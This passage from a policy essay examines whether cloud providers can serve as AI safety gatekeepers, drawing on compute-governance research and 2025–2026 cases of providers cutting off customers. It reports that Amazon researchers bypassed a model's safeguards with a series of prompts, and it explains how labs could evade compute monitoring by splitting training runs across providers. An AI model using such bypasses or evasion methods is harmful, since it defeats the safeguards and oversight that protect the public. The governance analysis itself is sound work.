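Large clouds could also lose more money. Three per cent of 2025 revenue is about $138 million for Anthropic and about $21 billion for Amazon.

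But hosts know less about the models. AWS didn't train Claude and may not know which dangerous abilities Anthropic found while testing it. Moderators can check a post against the rules by reading it, but they can't tell from a model's weights what people will do with it, even when the weights are open. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), by Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, examines this problem on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image models. It points out that a model can contain illegal material and also have many lawful uses.

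In 2022, for example, Hugging Face restricted and then disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. Some researchers wanted to study the model, while others objected that its developer had already used it to post thousands of messages there.

Liability could also make hosts block too much. Suppose a cloud earns $1,000 a year from a small customer and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the customer will cause a $50 million liability. The expected cost is $5,000, so the cloud would do better to refuse the customer, even though the customer would almost certainly cause no harm. Security researchers and small foreign companies would be especially likely to lose access, because their requests look unusual or their identities are harder to check.

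Gorwa and Veale still think that marketplaces that act carefully, fairly and proportionately could help regulators. The case for placing duties on hosts is strongest where they already have the information they need. AWS can keep a lab's safeguards switched on, tell the lab about a theft and suspend an account after a credible warning without judging how dangerous the model is.

A duty to act on warnings would still need protection for customers. A competitor could send AWS a false report about the software company that supplies the insurer's agent. If AWS suspended the company's account without checking the report, every insurer using that agent would lose it. The EU already requires online hosts to give reasons when they restrict a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms. A similar rule for hosted models, with a deadline for appeals, would make such mistakes easier to correct.

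## Can clouds act as safety gatekeepers while competing to sell computing power?

A gatekeeper is a company that can prevent misconduct by refusing a service the wrongdoer needs. A bank does this when it closes a money launderer's account. Cloud providers seem suited to this role because nobody can train or run a frontier model without a large data centre, and few companies own one. But a provider that refuses a customer loses the revenue, possibly to a rival with looser checks.

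### The four roles that Heim and colleagues propose

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want governments to use compute providers, the companies that run large numbers of AI chips, as intermediaries between regulators and labs. They compare this to aviation, where airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding to people who break the rules. A compute provider would have four roles:

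| Role | What the provider does | What it needs | Was it feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects weights and training data from theft | Guards, firewalls, separation between customers | Against opportunists, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Records who used how much computing | Billing and usage data | Yes, since providers already collect it |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their large jobs match what they say | Identity checks, measurements from the machines | Mostly, but not for details of code or data |
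| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | Control of accounts and machines | For a whole account, but not for one model among a customer's jobs |

Suppose the law requires a lab to notify the government before a very large training run, and the lab tells its cloud provider that it is only training several small models. The provider checks its records and finds that all the lab's machines worked together on one job for three months. It reports the lab to the regulator and, if the law allows, stops the machines.

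Heim and colleagues wrote mainly about rented machines. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, though they thought the same roles might help there. Enforcement is easier for a hosted model, because AWS knows which machines run Claude and can stop serving it. But it is harder to verify what customers use the model for. At June 2026 prices, Claude Opus 4.8 can write a thousand short emails for about $12.50, so AWS can't detect a fraudster from the amount of computing they buy.

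### What a provider can learn without reading customers' data

A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented, how they are connected and for how long. It can usually also measure how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Training a frontier model in 2024 used tens of thousands of chips, which worked at a steady rate and exchanged data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet, whereas a model serving customers exchanges data with them all the time. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often collect such measurements already, to keep their machines running well.

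The provider can also estimate the most computing that any one job could have used:

calculations = chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × time

If a customer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each runs at a third of its top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total is about 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's SB 53. But the customer may have divided that total among several smaller models, so the provider would need the other measurements to know whether it was one job.

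In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on measurements from individual machines distinguished AI jobs across ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy. If a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs a year and the law covered ten of them, software with that accuracy would catch nine or ten, but it would also wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990. Real customers also use more varied software than the researchers did. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that customers declare what their large jobs are for and that staff investigate doubtful cases.

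A customer can disguise a training run by using less efficient methods or splitting the work among several providers, though both make training slower and more expensive. A provider still can't learn from measurements of computing use whether the customer trained on dangerous biological data or ran its safety tests.

### What a gatekeeper needs

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examined when the law should hold people such as accountants, lawyers and employers liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. He argued that such liability makes sense only where punishing wrongdoers directly does not deter them enough and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse to help them. It can then work if gatekeepers can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, liability gives them enough reason to refuse, and refused customers cannot easily go elsewhere.

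#### Can a cloud detect misconduct?

A cloud provider can detect a very large training run, but it learns much less about what the resulting model can do. Detecting misuse of a hosted model depends on who may examine prompts across many requests, which varies by model and provider. When someone rents a few chips and runs an open-weight model on them, the provider sees an ordinary rented server.

#### Does it have reason to refuse?

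A cloud provider may refuse a customer to protect its reputation, avoid a lawsuit or satisfy a lab's contract. These reasons are weakest when the customer is a lab the provider partly owns. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly half of Amazon's backlog, and Amazon has invested in both. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a lab this closely tied have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers in these cases.

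The cost of refusing also depends on how soon the cloud can rent the machines to someone else. If a customer pays $10 million a month and a replacement starts a week later, refusing costs about $2.3 million. If finding a replacement takes six months, refusing costs $60 million.

#### Can the customer go elsewhere?

Gilson (1990) asked whether lawyers could act as gatekeepers against lawsuits that companies bring only to burden a rival. He argued that large clients had hired in-house lawyers, who could compare outside law firms and switch between them, so a firm that turned down a case was more likely to lose the client than to prevent the lawsuit.

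Clouds have the same difficulty. If each cloud independently refuses a dangerous customer nine times out of ten, the chance that all three of the largest clouds refuse is 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With ten clouds, it falls to 35 per cent.

| | Training a frontier model | Using a hosted closed model | Running a small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the cloud detect misconduct? | The size of the job, but not its purpose | Partly | Hardly |
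| Does it have reason to refuse? | Little, if it has invested in the lab | Some | Little |
| Can the customer go elsewhere? | Not quickly | Yes, unless the lab refuses too | Easily |

To act as a safety gatekeeper, a cloud needs both leverage over a customer and a willingness to use it, but these conditions do not occur together. A frontier lab would struggle to replace a large supplier quickly, but it is also the customer a cloud has most reason to keep.

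### Who else sells computing power?

In the third quarter of 2026, customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure worldwide, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives these shares from Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry:

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
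| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | – | 3% |
| Anthropic | – | 2% |
| CoreWeave | – | 2% |
| Salesforce | – | 2% |

The three largest clouds together had 61 per cent of the market. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), they had 63 per cent a year earlier and 61 per cent in 2023, so competition has not made the market as a whole much less concentrated. FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon’s cloud dominance as neoclouds rise* reports that in late 2025 Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, thought the newcomers were too small to affect the leaders' shares in the short term. The leaders lost only two points over the following year.

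These figures understate the newcomers' importance for AI because they include ordinary services such as databases. AI-specific services make up about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). If all of CoreWeave's revenue came from that third, it would have about 6 per cent of the market for AI-specific services, compared with 2 per cent of the whole market.

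CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, passed $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue at the end of 2025, up from almost nothing two years earlier, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale are also growing fast. Dinsdale expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and those companies can least afford to turn away customers who pay on time.

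Oracle is larger, and it offered Grok 4 while Microsoft was holding the model back. Labs are also becoming suppliers. Anthropic is in Synergy's top ten, and OpenAI has about 1 per cent of the market. When a lab trains a model in its own data centre, there is no independent provider to refuse it, which is why Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to companies' internal use.

Rivals also rent computing power to one another. If Synergy counts the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI's owner, SpaceX, Anthropic alone would account for about three-quarters of SpaceX's cloud revenue. Google now supplies its AI chips through Oracle and a company called Crux AI, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). It has also been buying more computing from outside suppliers to meet its own customers' demand (Qian, *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison*,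 2026). If Google sells a service that runs in another company's data centre, the two companies have to agree on who checks the customer and who can stop the machines.

A customer whom every American provider refuses could still try Alibaba, or Tencent, Huawei or Baidu, which each have about 1 per cent of the market. American limits on chip exports make these clouds a poorer choice for training a frontier model, but the limits matter less to someone who only wants to run an existing model.

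For now, the shortage of computing power strengthens cloud providers' position. Jassy told investors in October that customers use new capacity almost as fast as AWS adds it. A cloud with a queue of customers loses little revenue by refusing one. A lab that needs a gigawatt of power will not find another supplier in a week, although a fraudster who needs eight chips probably will. The shortage therefore helps clouds act as gatekeepers for frontier training, but only until the industry has built enough data centres to end it.

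### What happened when someone was cut off

#### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 11 June 2026, two days after the release of Fable 5, Jassy reportedly told senior Trump administration officials that users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to obtain restricted information about cyberattacks, according to Politico's account in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

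It is not clear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative or at the government's request. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, relies on a single unnamed source, who described Jassy as one of several technology leaders to raise concerns.

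Officials including the treasury and commerce secretaries spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards in general. The talks failed, and at 5:21 on Friday afternoon the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

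CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched both models off for everyone, on its own service and on platforms such as Bedrock, to be sure of complying, because it had no quick way to separate users by nationality. For example, an insurer's AWS account identifies the company but doesn't show the citizenship of the employee using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to separate users this way.

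On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick mentioned no duties for the clouds in the passage the article quotes.

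The government made this decision, and Anthropic chose how to carry it out. Kraakman distinguishes gatekeepers, who withhold their own support, from whistleblowers, who tell someone else about the problem. Based on the published accounts, Amazon was a whistleblower. AWS could have taken Fable off Bedrock before the directive, but those accounts contain no mention of it doing so.

The aim was closer to AI safety than in most other cases, since officials feared that people would use the model for cyberattacks. But a rule based on nationality fits that aim badly, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass, while the order barred Canadian and British researchers at Anthropic from their own work. The withdrawal was effective because only Anthropic could supply the models, so customers couldn't get them from another cloud. They could still use other companies' models, and critics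 quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) thought the shutdown gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up.

#### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

In its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. At the end of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

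Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all military contractors. If they had applied the announcement literally, they would have had to stop selling Claude and perhaps stop renting machines to Anthropic. In early March Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Defense Department. Google and Amazon took similar positions, and Microsoft supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the designation.

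The Pentagon thus singled out Anthropic, but the clouds decided how broadly to apply the designation. They had commercial reasons to read it narrowly, and nothing suggests that AI safety was their main concern. Still, by continuing to supply Anthropic, they made it easier for the lab to keep its restrictions. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) presents June's export controls as a continuation of this dispute, but Reuters reported that Anthropic's relations with parts of the government had begun to improve when the directive arrived.

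#### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing large quantities of Palestinians' recorded phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft forbids customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

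Microsoft said it had not read the unit's data and had relied on its own business records, including evidence of how much storage the unit used in the Netherlands. Heim and colleagues describe this kind of evidence, and here it was enough for Microsoft to act on. But Microsoft needed journalists to tell it what to look for. An earlier review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

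The Guardian also reported that the unit moved its data out within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to AWS. Microsoft made its own decision under pressure from employees and the public, and it aimed to stop surveillance rather than to control a dangerous model.

#### Parler and Grok

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, AWS stopped hosting the social network Parler because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks, which is a serious interruption for a social network. Most large hosts did not want its business, but it returned with a much smaller company that was willing to sell it hosting.

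| Case | Who decided | Main aim | Could the customer go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government, then Anthropic | National security, including cyber misuse | Not for these models |
| Pentagon's label, 2026 | Pentagon, with the clouds deciding its scope | Removing limits on military use | Civilian customers kept Claude |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Stopping mass surveillance | Yes, reportedly to AWS |
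| Parler, 2021 | AWS | Stopping violent posts | Yes, after five weeks |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Microsoft | Safety of the model | Yes, to Oracle |

Microsoft's delay of Grok 4 is the only case in the table in which a cloud provider acted on its own mainly because of concerns about a model's safety.

### Could common rules solve the problem?

#### The same rules for every seller

If every seller must refuse the same customers, a cloud that refuses them doesn't lose their business to a less careful rival. Anthropic could set one data-storage condition for Fable on every cloud, but nobody can set a common condition by contract for rented machines or open-weight models, so a government would have to impose one.

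National rules would still not cover foreign clouds. Heim and colleagues suggest that countries that control the supply of advanced chips could sell them only to countries with similar rules. They compare this to banking, where a country that ignores international standards on money laundering risks losing access to American banks. The plan would give other countries a strong reason to join, but it depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it could also hurt American chipmakers.

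#### Shared customer checks

A lab could split a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ calculations equally among three clouds. Each would record about 0.7 × 10²⁶, below a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and none would know about the other two. Combining the records would reveal the total. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast a customer is computing, because a lab that trains a model in stages, at one cloud after another, might never pass the threshold at any of them.

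They think splitting work across providers becomes harder as models grow. If the next generation needs ten times the threshold, a lab would have to use more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one, and few providers have that much capacity.

Providers already exchange information about customers to prevent fraud, so sharing records of very large jobs would not be entirely new. They would need protection from antitrust claims and would have to correct mistakes quickly. A customer wrongly refused by one cloud can now try another, but a shared blacklist could shut that customer out of all of them. Sharing the facts and letting each provider judge them would reduce this risk, though it would also let through a larger number of dangerous customers.

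Identity checks support all of this, but they mostly identify the company that holds an account. Anthropic could not have used them to determine which of its users were foreign nationals.

#### Proof without disclosure

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the data centre's operator cannot see into. The chip can also issue a signed statement of what it ran. A lab could use this to prove to a cloud that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities and got a certain result, while keeping the model and the test questions secret.

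This would give clouds some of the information they can't get from power use and billing. But when Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial data centres, and methods for verifying a whole training run were less developed than those for verifying a test. A signed statement proves only that a lab ran a particular test, so someone still has to decide whether the test was any good.

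### Objections to using clouds this way

#### Privacy

Customers may fear that a cloud provider that checks their work will read it. Heim and colleagues answer that their plan covers only the few companies able to train or run frontier models at large scale. A provider would keep its records to itself and report a customer only if it had good reason to suspect a violation.

That is a reasonable answer for training, where a provider can learn a lot from the number of chips. It doesn't help much with hosted models, because a provider that wants to detect fraud or hacking usually has to analyse what customers write.

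#### Political misuse

A government that can order clouds to cut off dangerous customers can also order them to cut off critics or foreign rivals. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Indian law did not require the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court. Companies outside the United States have reason to worry that a safety scheme would make such interruptions more common.

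Clouds could also misuse their power as gatekeepers. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how American regulators already make large companies inspect and punish their business partners. He thinks this can help regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

Supporters can reply that governments already have these powers. Anthropic received the June directive without a detailed explanation, after what it described as a 90-minute warning. A law that listed the grounds for a refusal, required written reasons and gave customers a quick appeal would protect them better, but only if the government had to use the new procedure instead of export controls. Otherwise, the clouds' new records would just give officials more information to act on.

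In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

#### Entrenched incumbents

Checks cost large clouds a smaller share of their revenue. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take about 0.01 per cent of AWS's annual revenue of $184 billion, but 2 per cent of the revenue of a neocloud that brings in $1 billion. Heim and colleagues would limit the burden by exempting small jobs and having public bodies provide standards and open-source tools. A neocloud that rents out enough machines to train a frontier model would still have to comply, but is probably large enough to afford it.

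Safety gatekeeping also conflicts with competition policy. The British and European measures that make it easier to leave a cloud help an insurer that wants a lower price, but they also help a customer whom AWS has refused for good reason. Locking customers in would be a poor way to make refusals effective, because it would restrict every honest customer to hinder a few dishonest ones. A safety rule that binds every seller would let regulators make switching easier without giving a refused customer somewhere else to go.
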